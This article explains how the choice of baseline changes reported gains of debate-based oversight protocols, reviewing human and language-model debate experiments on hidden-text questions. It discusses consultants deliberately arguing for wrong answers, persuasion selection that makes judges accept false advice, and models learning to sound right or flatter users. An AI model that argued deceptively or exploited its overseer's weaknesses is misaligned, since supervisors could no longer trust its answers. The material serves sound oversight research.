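# Choice of baseline in comparisons of AI oversight protocols

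## What an oversight protocol is compared with, and why the choice matters

An oversight protocol is a procedure that a person, or a weaker AI model, uses to check the work of a stronger model. Researchers test protocols on questions whose answers they already know and measure judge accuracy, the share of questions that a judge using the protocol answers correctly. Judge accuracy means little on its own. An accuracy of 76% is an improvement if the same judge gets 50% without help, but a decline if the judge could have got 90% by accepting whatever the stronger model recommended. Papers therefore report a protocol's benefit as a gain, which is judge accuracy under the protocol minus judge accuracy under some baseline. The choice of baseline affects the size of the gain and sometimes its sign.

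Oversight protocols are needed when a model knows more, or can do more, than the people who supervise it. Developers train models partly on human ratings, which pushes the models towards outputs that people score highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this method teaches a model to sound truthful without guaranteeing that it is. The difficulty already arises in ordinary work. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, mention a literature review, which takes a long time to evaluate, and a race condition in code (a fault that depends on the order in which parts of a program run), which takes careful reasoning to find.

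*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger case, in which an AI agent carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent's finished paper rests on many small decisions with several plausible options each, and on rules that nobody wrote into the instructions, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then writing up the most surprising one. Even an expert would find the result hard to judge directly. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight.

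Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as one answer in 2018. Two copies of a strong model try to convince a weaker judge of opposite answers. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the social-science case, one copy would defend the paper and the other would look for faults. If the second copy pointed to the discarded subgroup analyses, the judge would not have to audit everything else.

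The obvious alternative is a single adviser, a strong model that argues for one answer and may also answer the judge's questions. Papers call the adviser a consultant and the arrangement consultancy. Consultancy is closer to how people use AI now. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in the judge's position.

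### The baselines

The **unassisted judge** sees only the question and the candidate answers. Papers label this condition "naive" or "QA without article" (QA for question answering). A protocol that cannot beat this baseline has not helped the judge. The comparison also guards against crediting a protocol for what the judge already knew. A person may know the answer from general reading, and a model may know it because the question was in its training data. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) explains that accuracy after a debate can reflect this earlier knowledge, and that only a measurement without the debate can separate it from the debate's effect.

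The **judge with the source**, usually labelled "expert" or "QA with article", reads the full text that the question is about. This baseline serves as a ceiling. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) treat the unassisted judge as the worst case and the judge with the source as the best, so a protocol's result can be read as a position between them. A protocol is meant to work without the full reading, so falling short of the ceiling doesn't mean it has failed.

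In **assigned consultancy**, the experimenters tell the consultant which answer to defend, and in half of the cases that answer is wrong. Michael and colleagues introduced this baseline in their experiments at New York University to find out what adding an opponent to a single consultant contributes. The even split gives the judge the same starting odds as in a debate. Khan and colleagues also equalised how much the judge reads by giving a consultant 300 words per turn and each of two debaters 150. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used the baseline in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, but considered it weak because half of the time the judge's only source of help is arguing for the wrong answer. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue more bluntly in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that a win for debate over this baseline shows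 only that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing only the wrong side half of the time.

In **open consultancy**, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed it as the standard that debate should beat. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, prefer it as the cleaner baseline because the adviser never has to defend an answer it doesn't endorse. If debate beats open consultancy, it has improved on the adviser a supervisor would actually have.

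The last baseline, **double consultancy**, separates two changes that happen together when moving from assigned consultancy to debate. In a debate, the judge sees a case for each answer, and the two advocates reply to each other. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases side by side, but the advocates never see each other's arguments. Arnesen and colleagues added this condition to their experiments and use the difference between it and debate to measure how much refutation contributes. If the difference is close to zero, the judge benefited from comparing two cases, and the exchange between the advocates added little.

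### Hidden texts and visible problems

The value of these comparisons depends on what the judge can see. Many debate experiments use a hidden-text task, in which the advisers read a text, often a science-fiction story, and the judge sees only the passages they quote. An ordinary reader can then stand in for a supervisor who is less capable than the AI being supervised. Because the stories are invented, the judge can rarely guess the answer from general knowledge. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, the debaters revealed an average of 3.5% of the story.

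In other tasks the judge sees everything the advisers see, such as a mathematics problem with two proposed solutions, and lacks only the skill to tell which is right. Kenton and colleagues call these tasks "closed", and call tasks in which the advisers see more than the judge "extractive". They ran both kinds, and used one set of very difficult science questions both ways. In the closed version everyone had the question and two answers. In the extractive version the advisers also had an expert's written explanation of the correct answer, and the judge could see only extracts from it.

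The unassisted judge is a different baseline in these two settings. Judges asked about a story they have never read can do little more than guess, so almost any procedure that gives them genuine quotations should do better, whether or not the arguing helped. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that the judge has less information in this baseline than in the debate. When the problem is visible, the unassisted judge has all the material and may be quite competent, so a protocol has to improve the checking itself. A judge with the source is then no longer a separate baseline, because the unassisted judge already has the full text.

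Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks once the judge can read the passage, and they infer that some of the gain on hidden texts comes from fetching evidence. Fetching evidence is still useful. Michael and colleagues have in mind questions that draw on far more writing than any judge could read, where a supervisor would need someone else to find the right page. But finding evidence is different from exposing a flaw in an argument the judge can already see, and a gain over an unassisted judge on a hidden text combines the two. Kenton and colleagues want tests both with and without hidden texts because they expect future models to surpass people in reasoning and factual knowledge as well as in access to documents.

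### The arithmetic of one adviser

The gap between the two forms of single-adviser consultancy follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose the judge accepts the advice with probability *r* when the adviser is right and with probability *f* when the adviser is wrong. With two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice means choosing the correct answer. In assigned consultancy the adviser is right half of the time, so

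judge accuracy = ½(*r* + 1 − *f*).

Khan and colleagues compute their consultancy score this way, as the average of the two cases. Michael and colleagues found that, with GPT-4 as the adviser, human judges were correct 74% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. Averaging the two gives 80.5%, close to the 80% that they report overall.

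In open consultancy the adviser picks the right side with probability *p*, and the weights change accordingly:

judge accuracy = *p*·*r* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*).

If a judge believes everything, *r* and *f* are both 1. The judge's accuracy under assigned consultancy is then 50%, no better than chance, while under open consultancy it equals the adviser's own accuracy, *p*.

An invented example shows how this affects a reported gain. Suppose the judge is trusting (*r* = 0.9, *f* = 0.7) and the adviser is knowledgeable (*p* = 0.9). Assigned consultancy then scores ½(0.9 + 0.3), or 60%, and open consultancy scores 0.81 + 0.03, or 84%. A debate that reaches 76% on the same questions is 16 points better than assigned consultancy and 8 points worse than open consultancy, with the same judge and the same debate transcripts. The table adds the other baselines for a hidden-text task. All its numbers are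 invented, though the two consultancy scores and the score of the judge who always believes follow from the formulas.

| Baseline | What the judge has | Baseline accuracy | Gain of a debate at 76% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted judge | The question and two answers | 50% | +26 points |
| Assigned consultancy | One case, for the wrong answer half of the time | 60% | +16 points |
| Double consultancy | Two cases, written separately | 73% | +3 points |
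| Open consultancy | One case, for the adviser's own choice | 84% | −8 points |
| Open consultancy, judge always believes | The adviser's own choice | 90% | −14 points |
| Judge with the source | The full text | 95% | −19 points |

Subtracting the formula for assigned consultancy from the one for open consultancy gives (*p* − ½)(*r* + *f* − 1). If the adviser is right more often than not, open consultancy is the harder baseline to beat whenever *r* + *f* exceeds 1, which happens when the judge would agree more than half of the time with an adviser who is right only half of the time. Many language models lean this way. Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant in 72% of cases before they retrained it as a judge. At that rate *r* + *f* is 1.44, and with *p* at 0.9 open consultancy would score about 18 points higher than assigned consultancy. The human judges who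 faced GPT-4 in 2023 leaned the other way. Their *r* + *f* was 0.87, so at the same *p* open consultancy would have been the easier baseline by about five points.

The hypothetical judge in open consultancy scores 84%, while one who always accepts the model's recommendation scores 90%. The first judge gains 3 points by catching three in ten of the wrong recommendations but loses 9 by doubting one in ten of the right ones. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, therefore urge researchers to check whether a protocol outperforms simple deference to the model. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson. They say that blind trust would beat any protocol that pairs a weak judge with a strong adviser, because current models mostly argue for the correct answer, but that blind trust amounts to having no oversight. They also doubt that scores from open consultancy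 will carry over to future models, which may behave differently.

Both positions depend on *p*. In the example, open consultancy scores 30% plus 60% of *p*, so debate, at 76%, does better if the adviser picks the right side less than about 77% of the time. Real advisers can fall on either side of that threshold. Kenton and colleagues found that their adviser, Gemini Pro 1.5, chose correctly on 88% of hidden-text questions, 84% of closed ones and 71% of questions with images. An adviser trying to deceive the judge could make *p* much lower, and at *p* = 0 the judge in the example would be right only 30% of the time. Open consultancy is the fairer test of whether debate is worth the resources it uses when the adviser mostly tries to be right, but its high score is misleading when the adviser may be working against the judge.

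For simplicity, the comparison uses the same *f* in both settings, but *f* is probably higher in open consultancy. Kenton and colleagues found judges about equally accurate in the two settings when the adviser was right, but less accurate in open consultancy when it was wrong. They suspect this is because an adviser that chooses its own side tends to be wrong on harder questions, whereas experimenters assign sides regardless of difficulty. The correction is small if the adviser is rarely wrong. If *f* rises from 0.7 to 0.9 in the invented example, open consultancy drops from 84% to 82% but is still more accurate than the debate. With an adviser who is right 71% of the time, the same rise lowers accuracy by nearly six points.

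## Human debates at New York University: how consultancy became the baseline

Before researchers compared debate with consultancy, they compared it with giving judges no arguments. In 2022 a group centred on New York University ran two experiments in which judges saw arguments for both answers to some questions and no arguments for others. The group found no benefit from the arguments in either experiment.

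In the first experiment, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers to argue about questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions on texts of about 5,000 words, mostly science-fiction stories. One writer argued for the correct answer and another for a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger if that answer was wrong. The 194 judges worked online and had 90 seconds with the full story, enough to search it but not to read it.

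Judges saw the story alone, the story with the quotations, or the story with the quotations and the arguments. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers and careful readers had judged it the best decoy. Accuracy on those questions was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations and 71.7% with the quotations and arguments. Showing judges the quotations and arguments therefore raised accuracy by 3.7 points compared with the story alone, but lowered it by 1.6 points compared with the story and quotations. The ranking was the same on the remaining questions, which suggests that the quotations helped and the arguments didn't.

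The writers worked independently, so neither responded to the other's argument. The design was therefore a form of double consultancy rather than a debate, and Parrish and colleagues suspected that the lack of replies might explain the result. Distrust may also have contributed, since nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments and had chosen to ignore them.

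Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added the replies in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. New writers rebutted the existing arguments, and judges had five minutes for each decision instead of 90 seconds. The researchers kept only the better half of the 32 judges from a pilot. They also dropped the story-alone condition, because the first experiment had already shown that quotations help. The baseline was now a capable judge who could search the story and had quotations supporting both answers.

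Judges could abstain. When the payments favoured answering at 60% confidence or more, judges chose correctly on 74.8% of questions without the arguments, 72.8% after the opening arguments and 72.2% after the rebuttals. Excluding abstentions, 81% of their final answers were correct without the arguments and 78% with them. When the payments favoured abstaining below 75% confidence, 83% of the answers they gave were correct, with or without the arguments. None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers scored a sample of the arguments and rebuttals for quality, and both averaged above 7 out of 10, so poor writing is unlikely to explain why the arguments didn't improve accuracy.

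### People, a model, and people using a model

A month after the second debate study, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported an experiment with a different set of comparisons. The experiment used sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Experimenters pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people then try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experimenters use the experts' answers only to check the results.

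The participants chatted freely with an AI assistant that Anthropic had trained to be helpful. One group answered questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. The other answered QuALITY questions with a five-minute limit. Every question had four options, so random guessing would average 25%.

| Who answers | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
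| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, using the best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People using the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On the QuALITY questions, people using the model gained 28 points over people alone but only 10 over the model's best result. The 10-point gain is more useful for oversight, because only a comparison with the model alone can show that the people added anything.

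The samples were small, with 100 questions per condition and five participants per task. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one participant from each group. The excluded participants had scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model, so the task no longer had the sandwich structure for them. Including them would have raised the people-alone baseline by about 5 points on MMLU and 8 on QuALITY. The researchers acknowledge that the exclusions make it harder to notice cases where the model's help is useless. They also told participants the correct answer after every question, which a real supervisor would not have.

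Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the transcripts and found a simpler possible explanation for the MMLU gain. Participants who answered correctly had talked to the model less, and accuracy was highest when they hadn't talked to it at all. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's word on the rest. As a rough calculation, if people know 43% of the answers and guess the others, they get their 57%. If they copy the model instead of guessing, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, they score about 76%, close to the observed 75.4%. The strategy would do worse if the model tended to fail on the same questions as the people, but it could plausibly account for much of the gain without anyone catching a mistake by the model.

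The explanation fits QuALITY less well, because nobody knows the plot of a story they haven't read. Recchia and colleagues also found no link there between the length of a conversation and its success. In their own preliminary experiment, 192 people consulted GPT-3.5 on hard two-option questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Compared with the model alone, which was right 75% of the time, human involvement lowered accuracy to 69%.

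### Taking the story away from the judge

Samuel Bowman, who had worked on all three of the 2022 papers, was also on the New York University team that published the first positive result for debate on QuALITY. Michael and colleagues made three changes that they think explain why their result differed from those of the two earlier experiments. Their judges could not open the story at all, and could question the debaters between rounds. Debates also had no fixed end, so a debater always had to consider that the opponent might expose a false claim in another round.

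The first change also lowered the baseline, from a fairly accurate judge who could search the story for five minutes to one who could only guess.

The team recruited 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates from the university's debate team, who took turns as debaters and judges. They used hard QuALITY questions that most readers got wrong in 45 seconds but all readers got right with unlimited time. They removed questions that a reader could answer from one or two sentences of the story. They kept two answers for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one.

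The judge began each debate by giving a probability for each answer. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and after that they took turns. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotation. The software marked genuine quotations, so the judge could trust that the quoted words were in the story even when the argument around them was misleading. After each round the judge gave new probabilities and either ended the debate or asked for another round.

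The judge's score combined accuracy, confidence and speed:

judge's score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. Before any penalty for length, a judge at 90% scores −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong. Under a logarithmic rule of this kind, judges get the best average score by reporting what they actually believe. The penalty for continuing is there because judges could otherwise keep asking until the debaters had quoted the entire story.

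### Why the adviser was wrong half of the time

For consultancy, Michael and colleagues removed one debater. The judge could still ask questions, and knew which answer the remaining expert was defending but not whether it was correct. The researchers doubled the expert's limits to 1,500 characters a turn and 500 characters of quotation, so the judge could receive as much material per round as in a debate.

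The team describes consultancy as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training models on human ratings. People score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce whatever the second rates highly. Researchers had already documented mild cases of models learning to sound right instead of being right, such as flattering users by agreeing with them. Consultancy makes this danger explicit by instructing the expert to argue persuasively for a false answer.

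The consultant is dishonest exactly half of the time because Michael and colleagues wanted to match the odds in the debates. They acknowledge that a model trained on human feedback may well be right more often than that. But if the consultant had usually been right, a high score could have reflected the consultant's knowledge more than the judge's ability to supervise. The even split therefore suits a comparison of two ways of extracting information from an untrusted expert. Later critics object to it because the results are a poor estimate of what a supervisor would get from a single adviser in practice.

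### Ten points with people, none with GPT-4

With human experts, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The *p*-value was 0.04, so a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if the two methods were equally good. A rough 95% interval for the gain runs from about zero to 21 percentage points, so the experiment supports a benefit from debate but leaves its size uncertain.

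The debates were also shorter than the consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0. Judges saw 3.5% of the story in a debate and 5.8% in a consultancy, but were less accurate in consultancies. Debate's 10-point gain therefore can't come from debaters simply quoting more, though it could come from their choosing better quotes. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

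The team published one question in all its versions to illustrate this. The question asks why Pashkov, a Russian agent in a spy story called "The Cool War", sells small arms to two Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans. In the human debate, the judge at first leaned towards the wrong answer, that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. In the third round, the debater defending the correct answer quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he has taken from the Cubans in a stolen car. The judge's final probability for the correct answer was 99%.

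In the human consultancy, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer and kept returning to a line in which Pashkov favours "any disturbance close to the United States". The judge asked what evidence someone on the other side would use. The consultant said that the Cubans had been arrested with weapons, but never mentioned the invoice in the car. After eleven turns, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, noting that evidence might be hidden.

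When GPT-4 replaced the experts, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Human judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. Splitting the consultancies by which answer the adviser defended shows why.

| Adviser | Judge accuracy, adviser defends correct answer | Judge accuracy, adviser defends wrong answer | Consultancy overall | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | about 88% (inferred) | 60% | 74% | 84% |
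| GPT-4 | 74% | 87% | 80% | 78% |

Michael and colleagues report that dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. With honest consultants, judges were right about 88% of the time, a figure inferred from overall accuracy by assuming an even split between honest and dishonest consultants. As a dishonest consultant, GPT-4 fooled the judge only 13% of the time. Judges learned to ask it to summarize the whole story or give its view of the other answer, and its replies often revealed that it was being dishonest. The team suspects this was partly because GPT-4 had been trained to be helpful and honest.

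A consultant who lies badly makes assigned consultancy easy for the judge, because half of the cases contain visible signs of deception. If GPT-4 had been as good at deception as the human experts, with its honest cases unchanged, consultancy would have scored ½(74 + 60), or 67%, and a debate at 78% would have shown a gain of 11 points. That overstates the gain, since a better liar would also have been a more dangerous debater and might have lowered the 78%. But it shows how much of the missing gain could be due to GPT-4's poor lying, which raised the consultancy baseline. GPT-4 was also a weak debater, quoting about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters and rarely engaging with its opponent's points.

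The team reads the two results as a trend in which debate improves and consultancy gets worse as experts become more skilled. Debate's advantage over consultancy was −2 points with GPT-4 as the expert and +10 with human experts. Half of that 12-point rise came from better debates and half from a lower consultancy baseline. But the trend rests on only two kinds of expert, and the GPT-4 comparison is imprecise. Its rough 95% interval runs from 15 points in favour of consultancy to 10 in favour of debate, so the advantage with GPT-4 could be as large as the one with people.

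### The baselines that were missing

Michael and colleagues did not separately test judges without help. They relied on the probabilities judges gave before reading any arguments, which were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. It is reasonable to assume an unassisted accuracy of 50% for invented stories, which implies that even human consultancy raised accuracy by 24 percentage points.

The results look worse under the scoring rule than they do on accuracy. An unassisted judge who answers 50% scores −1. The average was −0.89 in human debates, −1.24 in human consultancies, −1.20 in GPT-4 debates and −1.16 in GPT-4 consultancies, so only human debates improved on the unassisted score. The penalty for extra rounds explains at most about 0.2 of the loss in each of the other three conditions. The rest comes from judges who were confident and wrong, and accuracy alone doesn't measure their confidence.

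The team also did not have anyone read the story and answer the same questions as a control. Instead, it estimated an accuracy ceiling of 92.5% from the debaters, who had read the stories and afterwards rated whether the official answer was correct. They considered about one question in ten fully arguable, and the team counted each of those as half right. The true ceiling may be higher, because a reader can sometimes guess which answer the question's author intended while disagreeing with it.

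We can use the same estimate to guess how accurate judges would have been in open consultancy. Suppose that human experts, free to choose, had picked the official answer 92.5% of the time, and that judges had believed honest and dishonest experts as often as they did in the experiment. Judge accuracy would then have been 0.925 × 88% + 0.075 × 60%, or about 86%.

| Baseline for the human debates (84%) | Baseline accuracy | Source of the figure | Gain |
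|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted judge | about 50% | Judges' opening probabilities | +34 points |
| Assigned consultancy | 74% | Measured | +10 points |
| Open consultancy | about 86% | Calculated from the split results | −2 points |
| Judge with the source | about 92.5% | Debaters' ratings of the questions | −8.5 points |

Only one of the four baselines was measured. The calculated figure for open consultancy assumes that the experts want to be right, and it would fall to 60% if they were trying to deceive the judge. Double consultancy can't be estimated from the data, so we don't know how much of the 10 points came from the debaters' replies.

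Data collection ran from February to August 2023, but the team developed consultancy only in June and brought in GPT-4 in July. By then the participants had months of practice with human debates and were still learning how to question a consultant, which probably favoured debate. The mix of judges also changed over the period, and judges differed widely in skill. Two of them were right in all 36 human debates they judged, while the others were right about 79% of the time. After the team adjusted for differences between judges, the gap between human debate and human consultancy was still statistically significant, but only just (*p* = 0.0487). The adjustment did not account for how much practice the judges had in each format.

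Other researchers quickly adopted consultancy as a baseline, starting with tests of language models as debaters on the same stories. In the March 2024 post *Open consultancy*, Roger called consultancy "the usual baseline in debate papers" and argued for replacing it.

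## Persuasive language models on hidden stories: one debate result, three different gains

The human debates at New York University left open whether debate would help when language models were the debaters. In February 2024, Khan and colleagues reported that it did, using stories from the same collection. They compared debate with an unassisted judge, assigned consultancy and a judge with the source, so their paper shows how much the measured benefit of debate depends on the baseline. GPT-4-Turbo, judging debates between copies of itself, chose the correct answer 76% of the time. It did 28 percentage points worse without help, 22 points worse with an assigned consultant and about 17 points better when it could read the story.

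### Making the arguments more persuasive

Khan and colleagues picked hard QuALITY questions much as the New York University team had, with one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer for each. They kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and called unambiguous.

Each debate had three rounds. The two debaters wrote at the same time, so they could respond to each other only from the second round on. A consultant also had three rounds, with questions from the judge in between. Because a consultant could write twice as much per round as a debater, every transcript had the same limit of 900 words. The limit mattered because the model judges preferred longer arguments, even when they were worse. The judges also tended to favour an answer for its position, so each model judged every transcript twice, with the answers swapped the second time.

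A simple program checked the quotations, ignoring capitalization and punctuation, and marked one as verified only if the remaining text matched the story exactly. At first GPT-4-Turbo gave unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones, and the researchers had to rewrite its instructions before it used the marks.

To make the models more persuasive, the researchers used best-of-16 sampling, which requires no training. A debater wrote 16 versions of its next argument. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which couldn't see the story, read each version next to a stock reply from the opponent, and the researchers kept the version that made this copy most likely to pick the debater's answer. They also selected the consultants' arguments for persuasiveness. The selection never uses the correct answer, so a supervisor could apply it to questions that nobody has solved. It also resembles a mild form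 of training a model to win approval.

The human judges were 21 paid annotators. The team picked them from a group of 30 based on how often they agreed with the others and how well they explained their decisions, and deliberately ignored their accuracy. In the main test, they made 953 judgements on 47 questions. Each judge read finished transcripts for some questions and could question the models between rounds for others. Being able to question the models made no difference to judges' accuracy in debates.

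### The gains side by side

| Baseline | Model judge: baseline accuracy | Model judge: gain of debate (76%) | Human judges: baseline accuracy | Human judges: gain of debate (88%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted judge | 48% | +28 points | 60% | +28 points |
| Assigned consultancy | 54% | +22 points | 78% | +10 points |
| Judge with the source | 92.5% | −16.5 points | about 89% | about −1 point |

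Compared with no help, debate raised the accuracy of both people and GPT-4-Turbo by 28 points. Compared with consultancy, the gain from debate was more than twice as large for the model as for people, even though people were more accurate than the model after debates. The gains over consultancy differ because a single consultant had already raised human accuracy by 18 points but the model's by only 6.

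Khan and colleagues read the transcripts behind every wrong human verdict. In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. In debates, an opponent could supply that evidence. The most common fault there, found in 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, was that the debater with the correct answer had quoted the wrong passages.

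Much of the gain over an unassisted judge may come from the quotations. In a separate test with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the researchers had the models argue without quoting, quote without arguing, or do both. Accuracy was lowest without quotations, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was much higher with quotations alone than with both, so compared with a judge who sees only the quotations, adding the debaters' arguments lowered accuracy. Parrish and colleagues had found the same ranking with human writers in 2022, though by a much smaller margin. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because they are easier for people to read and closer to how people use language models.

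Another way to combine the baselines is to ask how much of the distance between the worst and the best case debate covers:

share of the gap closed = (debate − unassisted judge) ÷ (judge with the source − unassisted judge).

For the model judge, the unrounded debate score of 75.6% gives 27.6 ÷ 44.5, or about 62%. Khan and colleagues calculated 60% on a larger set of 400 questions. For the human judges, the same formula gives 28 ÷ 29, or about 97%. This suggests that people who read a 900-word debate did almost as well as people who read the whole story.

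The human figure is much less certain, because Khan and colleagues took the 89% from the paper that introduced the dataset, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), and never asked their own judges to read the stories. In that paper, three new readers answered each of 367 questions, and the majority's choice was right on 89.1% of the hard ones. Judging by the overall scores, only about 160 of the questions were hard, so chance alone could have moved the result by about five points in either direction.

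The two groups also faced different tasks. The 2021 readers chose among four answers, while the 2024 judges chose between two, and the stricter selection had removed questions on which careful readers disagreed. Both changes should raise the ceiling above 89%, and Khan and colleagues treat that figure as a lower bound. But a majority of three readers is usually more accurate than one, and the judges worked alone. If the true ceiling were 95%, debate would have closed 80% of the gap. If it were 100%, debate would have closed 70%, not far above the model's share.

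The human score without help comes from a later experiment with 480 judgements on 24 other questions, so it depends heavily on how guessable those questions were. Still, it was measured directly, whereas the 50% for the judges at New York University was assumed. The judges in 2024 had to favour one answer, and they favoured the right one 60% of the time. If that also held for the earlier judges, the human debates gained 24 points over no help instead of 34.

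The model judge's measured ceiling of 92.5% came from GPT-4-Turbo reading the story, and the debaters were also GPT-4-Turbo reading the story. A supervisor would therefore have got roughly 92.5% by asking the stronger party for its answer and believing it. Debate scored 16.5 points lower, which is the accuracy a supervisor gives up to avoid having to trust the model.

### How persuasion lowers the consultancy score

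The paper's main claim is that as the models became more persuasive, debate became more accurate and consultancy became less accurate, so both changes increased debate's gain over consultancy.

To measure persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four language models. They varied the number of arguments each debater could choose from, and had some debaters rewrite their drafts in response to criticism. The debaters then met in a tournament, and the researchers rated them on the Elo scale, which is best known from chess. A debater had one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones. If *A* is the advantage, in rating points, of defending the correct answer, then in a debate between two copies of the same model

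judge accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*A*/400)).

With no advantage, the judge is right half the time, and an accuracy of 76% corresponds to an advantage *A* of about 200 points. The researchers found that *A* was larger for more persuasive debaters. They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings.

Consultancy has no opponent, so its accuracy depends on how often the judge believes a correct adviser (*r*) and a wrong one (*f*). The formula for assigned consultancy can be rewritten as

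judge accuracy = ½ + ½(*r* − *f*).

Selecting more persuasive arguments tends to raise both *r* and *f*. Here *f* rose faster, so accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest this happened because developers had trained the models on human ratings. The models already argued well for correct answers and badly for wrong ones, so the wrong side had more room to improve.

The models were bad at arguing for wrong answers partly because they often conceded. A debater that always conceded when assigned the wrong answer would give the judge a perfect score without testing the protocol. The researchers therefore adjusted the models' instructions to raise their win rate, not judge accuracy. Without this adjustment, the consultancy baseline would probably have been higher, as it was at New York University, where judges could tell when GPT-4 was lying.

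Suppose, for example, that a judge believes correct advisers 85% of the time and wrong ones 55% of the time, so assigned consultancy scores 65%. If selection for persuasiveness raises those rates to 94% and 86%, the score falls to 54%. Debate's gain over this baseline would then grow by 11 points even if debate's own score stayed the same.

The later figures are realistic. Arnesen and colleagues observed that the GPT-4-Turbo judge in this experiment agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Since half of the consultants were defending wrong answers, a judge with 90% agreement can be at most 60% accurate, and only if it believes every correct consultant and 80% of the wrong ones. At 100% agreement, accuracy is exactly 50%, which Khan and colleagues used as an endpoint when they drew a trend line through their consultancy results.

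The fall in consultancy accuracy is evidence of a real danger that training for approval will teach models to defend errors convincingly. But the size of that fall depends partly on the judge. The researchers selected arguments with the same model that later judged them, so the consultants were exploiting that judge's weaknesses. When Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants against a judge they had retrained to be less agreeable, accuracy showed no clear trend. They also consider it ambiguous whether debate accuracy in the 2024 experiment kept rising among the strongest, GPT-4-level debaters.

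The even split between correct and wrong advisers matters as well. If the adviser in the invented example had been right 90% of the time, the same gain in persuasiveness would have raised accuracy from 81% to 86%. The judge would have accepted wrong advice more often, but would also have accepted correct advice more often, and correct advice would have been nine times as common.

The human judges were harder to persuade, so their consultancy score stayed at 78%. Khan and colleagues also tested two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, with human judges. Both were less persuasive as consultants than GPT-4-Turbo, and their debates led to less accurate verdicts. This fits the claim that better debaters help judges, although the questions were different and the experiment was small.

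The gain also depended on the length of the exchange and how judges reached a verdict. In runs of up to six rounds, consultancy became more accurate, perhaps because continued questioning made the judge less inclined to agree. Debate did not improve, and model judges did best after one or two rounds. A comparison with more rounds would therefore have shown a smaller gain. Taking the majority of several GPT-4-Turbo verdicts increased the gain, adding about four points to debate and slightly lowering consultancy.

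Assigned consultancy remained a common baseline. Carro and colleagues used it in October 2026 with Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser, a far more capable model than those of 2024. Knowing how often the judge simply agreed with the adviser is more important when the adviser is stronger.

### Questions without a hidden text

Before settling on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues tried debate on questions that the judge could read in full, as they describe in an appendix. In one attempt, GPT-4 served as both debaters and the judge on ten sets of questions, including MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The baseline was GPT-4 answering alone, using whichever of several standard prompting methods worked best. Debate was less accurate than this baseline on every set except TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit common misconceptions.

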